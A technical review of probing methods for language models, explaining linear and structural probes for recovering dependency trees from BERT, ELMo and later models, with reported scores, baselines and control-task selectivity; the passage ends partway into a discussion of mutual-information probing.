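# Syntax, colour and direction in language models: what probing shows about learned abstractions

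## What a probe measures and what counts as an abstraction

Probing tests what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher records the numbers that a language model computes while processing sentences, then trains a second, much smaller model to predict some property of each sentence from them, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. If the small model succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about that property. Researchers have used this and related methods to argue that models trained only on text represent the grammatical structure of sentences, something like the human colour space, and the layout of directions such as north and left.

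The earliest probing studies of word vectors date from 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The approach flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found many things that could be recovered from language models (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), though it is harder to say what these findings prove.

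### Words as vectors

A language model learns by predicting words. In next-word training, which OpenAI used for its GPT models, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. In masked-word training, which Google used for its 2018 model BERT, the training program hides some of the words, and the model assigns probabilities to the missing words using the words on both sides. After each prediction, the program compares the probabilities with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's weights. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) includes the test sentence "The boy that holds the keys [gap] to the movies". A good model should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", even though the nearest noun, "keys", is plural and nobody labels subjects or verbs during training.

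A language model turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every word from the previous layer's vectors, including those of other words in the text. The version of BERT that Lasri and colleagues studied has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Machine-learning researchers call any such vector a representation, hidden state or activation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more before they say that a state represents something, as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, and some confusion in this field comes from mixing up the two senses of "representation".

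The layers matter because they add context to each word's vector. At BERT's input, a hidden verb has the same vector in every sentence, so that vector cannot indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural. Lasri and colleagues found that this information builds up layer by layer, and that a probe can recover nearly all of it by the middle layers.

There is reason to expect a model that learns to predict words to develop some sensitivity to syntax. In the 2019 post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one with no food, so a sensible continuation has the chef stocking up and going back to the restaurant. A model that links "was" to "chef" will predict such continuations better than one that links it to "store". The example leaves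 open what form this sensitivity takes.

Most of the evidence on syntax comes from a narrow range of models and languages. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the design behind both BERT and GPT. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results collected, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. About 69% of the articles test only English.

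### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher starts with sentences in which annotators have marked each subject as singular or plural. The language model processes these sentences with its weights frozen, and the researcher stores each subject's vector at one chosen layer. The researcher trains the probe to predict the labels from most of these vectors, then scores it by the share of the held-out vectors it labels correctly. Repeating this at every layer shows where a property is easiest to recover. For syntax, that is usually the middle layers, as Graichen and colleagues found among 56 studies that reported a location.

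The simplest probe is linear. For a two-way property it computes

p(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

where r is the word's vector, θ a list of weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, θ picks out a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe's answer depends only on how far along that direction a word lies.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 80% of the subjects in the test set are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 80. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with the score from always giving the most common answer, and with the scores of probes trained on input-layer vectors, which contain no information about context, or on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes recover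 a good deal even from the random copy. Researchers may also train the probe on a control task with randomly assigned answers to see how much it can learn by memorising.

Researchers prefer linear probes because it can be unclear whether the structure a probe finds is in the vectors or in the probe itself. A good parsing program can work out most of a sentence's grammar from its words, and Lasri and colleagues cite a result by Pimentel and others that, under a weak assumption, a model's contextual vectors contain as much information as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore do the parsing itself, and its success would reveal little about what the language model had computed. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in a vector, so if it succeeds on new cases, the model has probably already put the property into an accessible form.

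Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the strongest probe available to estimate how much information the vectors hold. That follows if the goal is to measure total information. For learned abstractions, total information seems the wrong measure because so much of it is already in the sentence, and how easily a probe can recover the information is more relevant.

The failures of linear probes, however, are hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the stones on the board as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The first probes did poorly because of the labels the researchers had chosen, even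 though the model's vectors already encoded the board.

A linear probe can also memorise its training data. With 768 weights and a constant, it can fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 vectors, except in rare cases where the vectors' positions prevent it. This problem is manageable for syntax, because treebanks supply many thousands of words. But there are few colour and direction words, so a perfect fit to the training words is meaningless unless the probe is also tested on words left out of training.

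### Why syntax, colour and direction

Researchers have to decide in advance what to probe for, which Belinkov lists as one of the method's limits. This limit matters least where an independent theory already describes the structure in detail.

Syntax can be represented by a dependency tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. *Counting trees* (2025) gives the example "She stayed while I lit the fire". The main verb "stayed" is the root. "She" and "lit" depend on "stayed"; "while", "I" and "fire" depend on "lit"; and "the" depends on "fire". The distance between any two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Stayed" and "lit" are three places apart in the sentence but one link apart in the tree. "While" and "I" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. The tree is testable because its distances differ from those in the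 word order. Linguists have annotated collections of such trees in more than 140 languages under a shared scheme called Universal Dependencies, according to *A Compositional Typed Semantics for Universal Dependencies* (2024).

The trees are partly a matter of convention. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020), the scheme's own description, states that the status of links to function words such as articles and auxiliaries is controversial, and that some relations are technical devices for representing flat structures as trees. A model that departs from the annotation in places is not necessarily wrong about the grammar.

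CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. Orange lies between red and yellow, far from blue. Directions also have a geometry. North is opposite south and at a right angle to east. Left and right are opposites too, but their compass bearings change as the speaker turns. Before looking at any model, a researcher can write down which items in each of the three domains should be close together and which should be far apart.

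### Four claims

Reports that a model "has" syntax or colour can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs. Four claims need separating:

1. The property is decodable: some probe recovers it from the vectors, on held-out cases, better than the baselines do.
2. It is arranged as the theory says: distances or angles among the vectors match those of the tree, the colour space or the compass.
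3. It holds across new words and contexts, including ones unlike those on which the researcher fitted the probe.
4. The model uses it: changing the property inside the vectors changes the output in the way the theory predicts.

Decodability is the weakest of these. A probe could sort colour words into warm and cool even if the vectors sat in an order no person would recognise. Arrangement is a stricter test. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that some models place the days of the week on a circle. A probe might identify the day correctly even if the seven points were scattered anywhere, so the circle is a further finding, because it matches the way the days repeat. For syntax, the corresponding test is the structural probe, which looks for a linear map under which distances between word vectors approximate distances in the tree.

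A regularity counts as an abstraction if it still holds when the words and circumstances change. Regularities fail this test more often than one good result would suggest. According to Lee and colleagues, the 2014 GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" on one test, but under 30% on a larger one. Graichen and colleagues note that models often do worse on grammatical agreement when the words are rare or invented. Lee and colleagues conclude that any claim about a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the property and the set of texts. This seems right, because without those details nobody can tell which result would refute the claim.

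Whether a model uses the information a probe finds is a further question. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person finding their way through the city uses only the information about the streets. Yetman and Harding both count information as a representation only if the system uses it.

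A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use to make its prediction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small next-word model has processed "The dogs by the gate" and must predict a verb. Its final vector has one direction that records the number of the subject, "dogs", and a separate direction that records the number of the latest noun, "gate". The last step of the computation uses only the latest noun's number, so the model gives "barks" a higher probability than "bark". A researcher trains a probe for subject number on sentences where the two nouns vary in number independently, and it scores 98% on new ones. Subject number is therefore decodable, since the latest noun's number would give the right answer only half the time. But erasing the subject-number direction doesn't change the model's verbs, while reversing the latest-noun direction switches them between singular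 and plural.

In ordinary text the most recent noun is often the subject, so this model's verbs would usually be correct. Someone who saw correct verbs and a high probe score might easily conclude that one explained the other.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences with singular subjects, so grammatical number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered subject number from those networks with roughly 76–80% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and did about as well on networks trained with a mix of singular and plural subjects. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

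Larger models show the same split between what can be decoded and what affects predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined whether four models encode the category a thing belongs to. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the category could often be decoded reasonably well, but the directions the method found only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

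A model cannot use information that its vectors lack, so, as Lasri and colleagues put it, extractability is necessary for use but not sufficient. If a model uses some information, some probe can extract it, though a linear probe may not. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by altering the vectors and observing the effect on the output. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions. Of the 147 that involved probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though some of that success rate may reflect publication bias. The literature on syntax therefore offers much stronger evidence about what information models contain than about how they use it.

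### Text and the world outside it

A dependency tree describes the text itself, whereas colour and direction concern surfaces, light and places, which a text-only model never encounters. Grounding usually means the connection between a word and the things, perceptions or actions it is about. This field began with the question of whether a model can learn the structure of the world outside text from text alone.

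There is no obvious reason why a language model trained on text could not represent the world. Sentences carry information about what their writers saw, in the same sense that smoke carries information about fire. Sighted people call sunsets orange and red more often than green, and people with maps write that Norway is north of Denmark. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already probed for the situation a text describes, such as whether a chest in a story is empty at a given moment, rather than for the grammar of the sentences.

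But a text-only model might capture only how people talk about colours. Yetman argues that language models process information using representations, but deliberately leaves open whether these concern features of text or of the world. Philosophers disagree about whether matching structure would amount to grounding. The empirical question is narrower and easier to test. If a model trained without images places orange between red and yellow, the ordering must have come from patterns in what people wrote or from the probe.

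## Recovering parse trees from word vectors

Probing for syntax avoids the problem of grounding, but it requires comparing a tree, which is a set of links between words, with the lists of numbers that a language model computes. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) does this by turning each tree into a table of distances between words and looking for the same distances among the word vectors of two language models. Much of the later work on trees in word vectors uses this structural probe or a variant of it.

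### From links to distances

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, regardless of their positions in the sentence. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, even though "store" comes right before "was". Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, so the full table of distances is enough to redraw the tree, except for the direction of its links.

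The raw vectors are unlikely to match this table, since they also contain information about meaning, position and much else. The probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix B, which can discard most of that information. It predicts the tree distance between words i and j as

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the two words' vectors at one layer, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector, meaning the sum of the squares of its entries. The same B has to work for every sentence, and the prediction for a pair of words depends only on those two words' vectors.

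Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it gave better results than the ordinary distance, but they left open why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) gave a geometric explanation. Suppose each link in the tree has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others, and crossing a link means moving one step of length 1 along its axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the sum of the squared steps between them, which equals the number of links.

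Take the words "keys to cabinet are", from a sentence such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". Let "keys" depend on "are", "cabinet" on "keys", and "to" on "cabinet". With three links there are three axes:

- are = (0, 0, 0)
- keys = (1, 0, 0)
- cabinet = (1, 1, 0)
- to = (1, 1, 1)

The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2, and from "are" to "keys" it is 1. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence, but "keys", which makes the verb plural, is closer in the tree.

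This example has no branches, so ordinary distances would work too, with the four words at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line. They stop working once "the" goes back in front of "keys". "The" is two links from "are", with "keys" halfway between them. Ordinary distances add up like this only on a straight line, so "the" must lie one step beyond "keys" on the line from "are". "Cabinet" must lie at the same point for the same reason, although it is two links from "the". PAIR, a research group at Google, shows in an online explainer that every branching tree contains this configuration, so ordinary distance can't reproduce any of them exactly, but squared distance can. In this example, adding a fourth axis puts "the" at (1, 0, 0, 1), which is at squared distance 2 from "cabinet", now at (1, 1, 0, 0).

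An exact arrangement of a 20-word sentence needs 19 axes, one for each link. A model could come close without a separate axis for every possible link, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* multiplies the vectors for "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" by B and plots the result beside an exact arrangement of the same tree and one whose branches point in random directions. The three plots look alike, though this is a comparison by eye.

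### Training the probe and drawing a tree

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, with trees in a scheme called Stanford Dependencies. Training adjusts only B, in small steps that reduce the total error

Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over pairs i, j | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where d(i, j) is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the result.

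The probe predicts a distance between every pair of words in a new sentence. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The algorithm can start from any word and repeatedly add the word closest to one already in the tree. Starting from "are" in the example, it adds "keys", then "cabinet" through "keys", then "to" through "cabinet". It doesn't link "are" directly to "cabinet" because "cabinet" is closer to "keys".

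The main score is the undirected attachment score, the percentage of true links that appear in the resulting tree. Hewitt and Manning also ranked word pairs by predicted distance and correlated this ranking with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement. This second score covers all word pairs, including those far apart in the tree.

A distance is the same in both directions, so the distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root of the sentence. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. The depth probe has its own matrix and predicts depth as the squared length ‖Bh_i‖². In the worked example, a single arrangement of the words can give both the distances and the depths. With "are" at the origin, the squared lengths of "keys", "cabinet" and "to" are 1, 2 and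 3, which are also their depths.

### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested two sizes of BERT and the older ELMo, a 2018 model that processes text with recurrent networks running in both directions. They compared these with four baselines. The first links each word to the next. The second uses ELMo's input vectors, which contain no information about context or word order. The third replaces each word's input vector with a weighted average of all the input vectors in the sentence, halving the weight with each step away from that word. The fourth passes the input vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, which mixes in context but has learned nothing about language.

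| Vectors | Links recovered (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of input vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
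| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Linking each word to the next recovers almost half of the links, because many English words depend on a neighbour. The random layer does better, although Hewitt and Manning found that most of its trees differed only slightly from this simple chain. The important result is therefore the gap between 59.8% and 82.5%, which is what training on text added. The gap is large, but at 82.5%, a 20-word sentence with 19 links would still have about three of them wrong.

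In all three models, the probe uses only a small part of each vector to recover the tree. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could output, scores stopped improving at around 64 to 128, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the original vectors.

These results support the first two of the four claims in the previous section for English newspaper text, that the tree is decodable and that distances among the vectors approximately match distances in it. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same vectors. They chose a weaker probe to test a stricter hypothesis, that a single linear map recovers the tree distance between every pair of words. They didn't test whether BERT uses these distances, though Hewitt's post includes a few agreement examples in which subject and verb stay close as more nouns come between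 them.

### Which tree the vectors match

An attachment score also depends on the trees the annotators drew. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two annotation schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies links content words directly and attaches prepositions and auxiliaries to them. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead attaches content words to prepositions and auxiliaries. Under Universal Dependencies, "cabinet" depends on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinet". SUD puts "to" between "keys" and "cabinet", which moves "cabinet" from two links away from "are" to three.

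To get trees with directed links, Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two probes. They allowed links only from the shallower word to the deeper one, scored each link by how close the two words were, and searched for the best-scoring tree. On average, the vectors of multilingual BERT (a version of the model trained on 104 languages) fitted Universal Dependencies better, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The advantage exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese in the middle layers. The vectors fitted Universal Dependencies less well for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in the earliest and latest layers.

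Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether SUD trees are harder to parse by training full parsers on both schemes. The parsers did almost equally well, attaching 89.9% of words correctly for Universal Dependencies and 89.6% for SUD. But Universal Dependencies trees are flatter, with a longest path down from the root that averages 4.2 links, compared with 5.9 in SUD. The advantage of Universal Dependencies was correlated with differences of this kind. Unlike a normal parser, a structural probe has to reproduce distances, so it may simply do better on flatter trees. It would be premature to conclude that BERT's training led it to one linguistic theory over another.

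### The same structure in different languages

If B captures something general about grammar, a probe trained on some languages should work on others. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, tested this in 11 languages. When they trained and tested the probe on the same language, it recovered 76.8% of links on average, compared with 47.9% for the simple chain and 52.9% for a copy of the model with randomised layers. When they trained it on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh, the average was 70.4%, so most of the improvement over the baselines remained even with no parsed sentences from the test language in the training data.

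The results varied a lot by language. When the probe had no training data in the language being tested, the score for Spanish dropped only from 79.4% to 75.5%, but the score for Chinese dropped from 66.3% to 51.3%, not far above its best baseline of 44.2%. The method also can't fully separate shared grammar from shared vocabulary, since multilingual BERT uses some of the same word pieces in several languages. Chi and colleagues did find some transfer between languages with few pieces in common.

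French allowed a more specific test, because some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages where adjectives almost always come first, such as German and English, recovered 84% of French adjective-noun links when the adjective came first and 86% when it came after. The probes evidently don't depend on one fixed order. But an adjective is usually close to its noun in either order, so a probe that tends to link neighbouring words would also do well here.

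For each link between a dependent and its head (the word it depends on), Chi and colleagues multiplied both words' vectors by B and subtracted the dependent's from the head's. They then plotted these differences in two dimensions. Links with the same grammatical relation tended to cluster together, even across languages, so that English and French subjects appeared together. The probe can't have memorised these groups, because B was trained only on distances, without labels such as "subject" or "object". In the copy of the model with randomised layers, the clusters formed around particular words instead and hardly overlapped across languages.

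The clusters didn't match the Universal Dependencies labels exactly. Adjectives before the noun clustered separately from adjectives after it, which suggests that word order still affects the vectors. Articles, possessives and demonstratives also formed separate clusters, although Universal Dependencies classes them all as determiners. Chi and colleagues judged the match by eye, and they saw no clear pattern when they reduced the data to two dimensions with a simpler method. The results are good evidence that the vectors contain information about grammatical relations, but weaker evidence that they fall into natural groups.

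### Adding the type and direction of a link

The clusters may explain why squared distance works so well. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of how neural networks might encode relations, mentions that the difference between two words' vectors might represent the link between them. The difference vectors for different kinds of links would then point in different directions, much as the geometric argument requires.

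Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe around this idea. Their starting point was that distances alone can't separate "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". The polar probe uses distance to represent whether a link exists, and angle to represent its type and direction. It is still a single matrix B, but training now reduces the sum of two errors:

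distance error + λ × angle error

The distance error is the one Hewitt and Manning used. The angle error compares pairs of links. For each link, s is the difference between the two words' vectors, and the error uses the cosine of the angle between Bs for one link and Bs for the other. The target cosine is 1 (same direction) if the links are of the same type and 0 (perpendicular) if the types differ. The constant λ, set to 10, controls how much the angle error counts.

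To classify a new link, the researchers compare its difference vector with the average vector for each type and choose the closest match, ignoring the sign. The sign then shows which word is the head, because swapping the two words reverses the vector.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on English web text annotated with Universal Dependencies. They scored it by the share of links whose connection, type and direction were all correct. The probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, and 62.9% and 60.6% on two larger next-word models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Scores for all three models were highest at layer 16. On Llama 2, the polar probe recovered undirected links about as well as the original structural probe, so adding angles barely reduced accuracy. A space of 128 dimensions gave the best results.

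The polar code can meet its two goals only approximately, because they conflict. In "the big red ball", "big" and "red" both modify "ball". If every adjective link had the same length and direction, both adjectives would be at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. The code's accuracy on ordinary sentences indicates that the conflict is tolerable.

Word classes may also offer a simpler explanation for part of the success. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well angles separated links of the same type from links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, but the untouched vectors already scored 80%, more than the original structural probe's 74%. The researchers suggest the untouched vectors did well because nouns, verbs and other word classes occupy different regions. A line from an article to a noun would then differ from a line between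 a noun and a verb, whatever the syntax of the sentence. Subjects and objects are a better test because both typically link a noun to a verb, and the polar probe did separate them. In English, though, subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it, so word order could also help separate them.

### A non-linear probe

All of these probes rely on a linear map, and nothing guarantees that a model's training would produce vectors that suit one. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but passed the squared distance through a curve:

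2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. For small distances this behaves like the original probe. For large ones it levels off and never exceeds 2. The new probe has exactly as many trainable numbers as the old one, so its size can't explain any improvement.

White and colleagues tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT. The attachment score rose in all six languages they tried, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also noted that the curve resembles the formula for attention, the mechanism by which each word's vector takes in information from other words. BERT might therefore have learned a format that its attention layers can easily use.

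The resemblance is suggestive, but the scores don't show that the encoding is non-linear. The curve always rises, so for any given B it leaves the order of the distances unchanged, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. Removing the curve after training B with it would therefore give exactly the same trees. This means that a linear map that recovers 62.8% of the English links exists, but the original training method didn't find it.

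This is probably because the curve flattens out at long distances, so training concentrates on words close together in the tree, as White and colleagues point out. Only those pairs matter for the attachment score. The correlation with the full set of tree distances fell in English, Finnish and Korean even as the attachment score rose. Chi and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a probe can get a perfect attachment score by putting linked words close together and everything else far apart, without reproducing the longer distances.

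### Which links are easy to recover

Average accuracy hides large differences between links. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as words get further apart in the sentence. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

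Links inside fixed expressions and links to passive auxiliaries were among the easiest for the probe to recover. Links between whole clauses were among the hardest, such as the adverbial-clause link from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency didn't explain the difference, since links to adverbial clauses are about as common as links to passive auxiliaries, but the probe recovered far fewer of them.

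Three properties accounted for about 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the linked words in the sentence, how widely that distance varies, and the variety of words that serve as the head. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety in bits, counting similar words as partly the same, so one extra bit means roughly twice as many distinct heads. With the two distance properties held constant, each extra bit went with a score about 8 points lower. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect.

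Recovery gets worse as the heads become more varied. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a measure of how limited abstraction is in language models. It might also happen because the probe's single linear map is too simple to cover many different kinds of heads.

### How trees build up across layers

In 2019 the structural probe did best on BERT's middle layers, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found a similar pattern with 13 probes on a range of models. Scores rose from the input to a plateau in the middle of the network, then fell moderately towards the end. Peak attachment scores were between 56% and 67% on English web text.

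*Derivational Probing* (2025) looks at which parts of the tree appear first. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the small phrases are "the film", "positive reviews" and "from critics", and the main clause consists of the links between "received" and its direct dependents. The researchers trained a probe at each layer and measured how much each part's score improved from one layer to the next. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its share of the total improvement. For example, if a score rose by 20 points at layer 2 and 10 at layer 5, the average would be (2 × 20 + 5 × 10) / 30 = 3.

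They applied this to 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, small phrases developed in earlier layers than the main clause. In GPT-2, both developed at about the same layers. The difference isn't surprising, because a next-word model like GPT-2 can't use later words in the sentence.

The pattern in BERT may reflect distance more than grammar. The words inside a small phrase are usually neighbours, while a verb can be several words away from its subject or object. Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers recover longer links better. This fits the bottom-up account, but it would also happen if layers connected nearby words first, regardless of grammar. Comparing small phrases with main clauses whose links span the same number of words would help to separate the two explanations.

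*Derivational Probing* also reports that when BERT got subject–verb agreement wrong, the main clause formed too early in the smaller model and too late in the larger one. Each model made fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 sentences, so this is weak evidence for an ideal layer.

### How trees emerge during training

The untrained baselines show that most of the structure appears during training. Researchers can find out when by probing copies of a model saved at different stages. They often use Pythia, a family of open next-word models whose developers released many such copies.

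*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) measures how far the vectors of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model move when a sentence's syntax changes. This distance increased steadily throughout training, whereas the model's ability to predict text improved sharply at the start. Such distances can also grow because the vectors get longer, so a probe's results are easier to interpret.

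Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained structural probes on text models and speech models. The speech models, called Wav2Vec 2.0, learn by filling in hidden stretches of audio and receive no text. The researchers used a speech synthesiser to read out the sentences of an English treebank, then correlated distances in each model with distances in the trees.

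Llama 2 13B's best score was 0.82, and a Pythia model with about a tenth as many parameters reached 0.81. Larger text models therefore gained little on this test, whereas scores on a similar test of word meaning kept rising with size across the Pythia family. A speech model with only 94 million parameters reached 0.76. During its training, the distances between speech sounds emerged first and syntax last, after much more input. Orhan and colleagues estimate that models need between 100 and 10,000 times as much language as children do to develop these structures.

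The 0.76 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because speech models trained on music or environmental sounds also scored fairly high, despite little or no exposure to English sentences. Orhan and colleagues traced this to the chain of neighbouring words, which resembles a real tree closely enough to produce a good correlation. They therefore also correlated each model's distances with the chain. The vectors of models trained on English speech matched the true tree better than the chain, but those of the other models, including ones trained on French, did not.

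*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) ran the same comparison on copies of models saved during training. In every model trained on speech, the match with the true tree eventually became closer than the match with the chain. In a model trained on recordings without speech, the match with the chain stayed closer.

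## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on that training as well as on the language model's vectors. A probe that predicts parts of speech might find them in the vectors, or it might identify each word from its vector and learn from the labels which part of speech that word usually has.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task to find out how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that if "cat" came out as an adverb, it was an adverb in every sentence. They drew the labels from the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, in about the same proportions as the real ones. No language model can have learned these labels from text, because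 they didn't exist before the experiment. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and recalling its label from the probe's own training. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo. They compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which can pick up non-linear patterns. In a second task, the probe had to find each word's head in the dependency tree. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear. It scored each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix.

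| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Head (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. But even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, got 71.2% of the random labels right. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the larger probe had far more capacity than it needed.

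Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's input vectors reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points below the second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information the model has computed about the word's part of speech.

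The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, but the results for heads show a weakness in this measure. The probe with one hidden layer did better on the random rules than on the real heads. This does not show that ELMo's vectors contain nothing about heads, because the random rule depends only on the word, whereas the real head depends on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity therefore subtracts accuracy on an easy task from accuracy on a harder one.

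The same thing happens with linear probes on newer models. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed two Pythia models through training. Selectivity stayed negative for the length of a word's dependency link and for the word's depth in the tree. This means only that a word's identity is easier to recover than its place in the tree.

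### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that learns the task and vectors that contain the answer. They defined probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the labels T and the vectors R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

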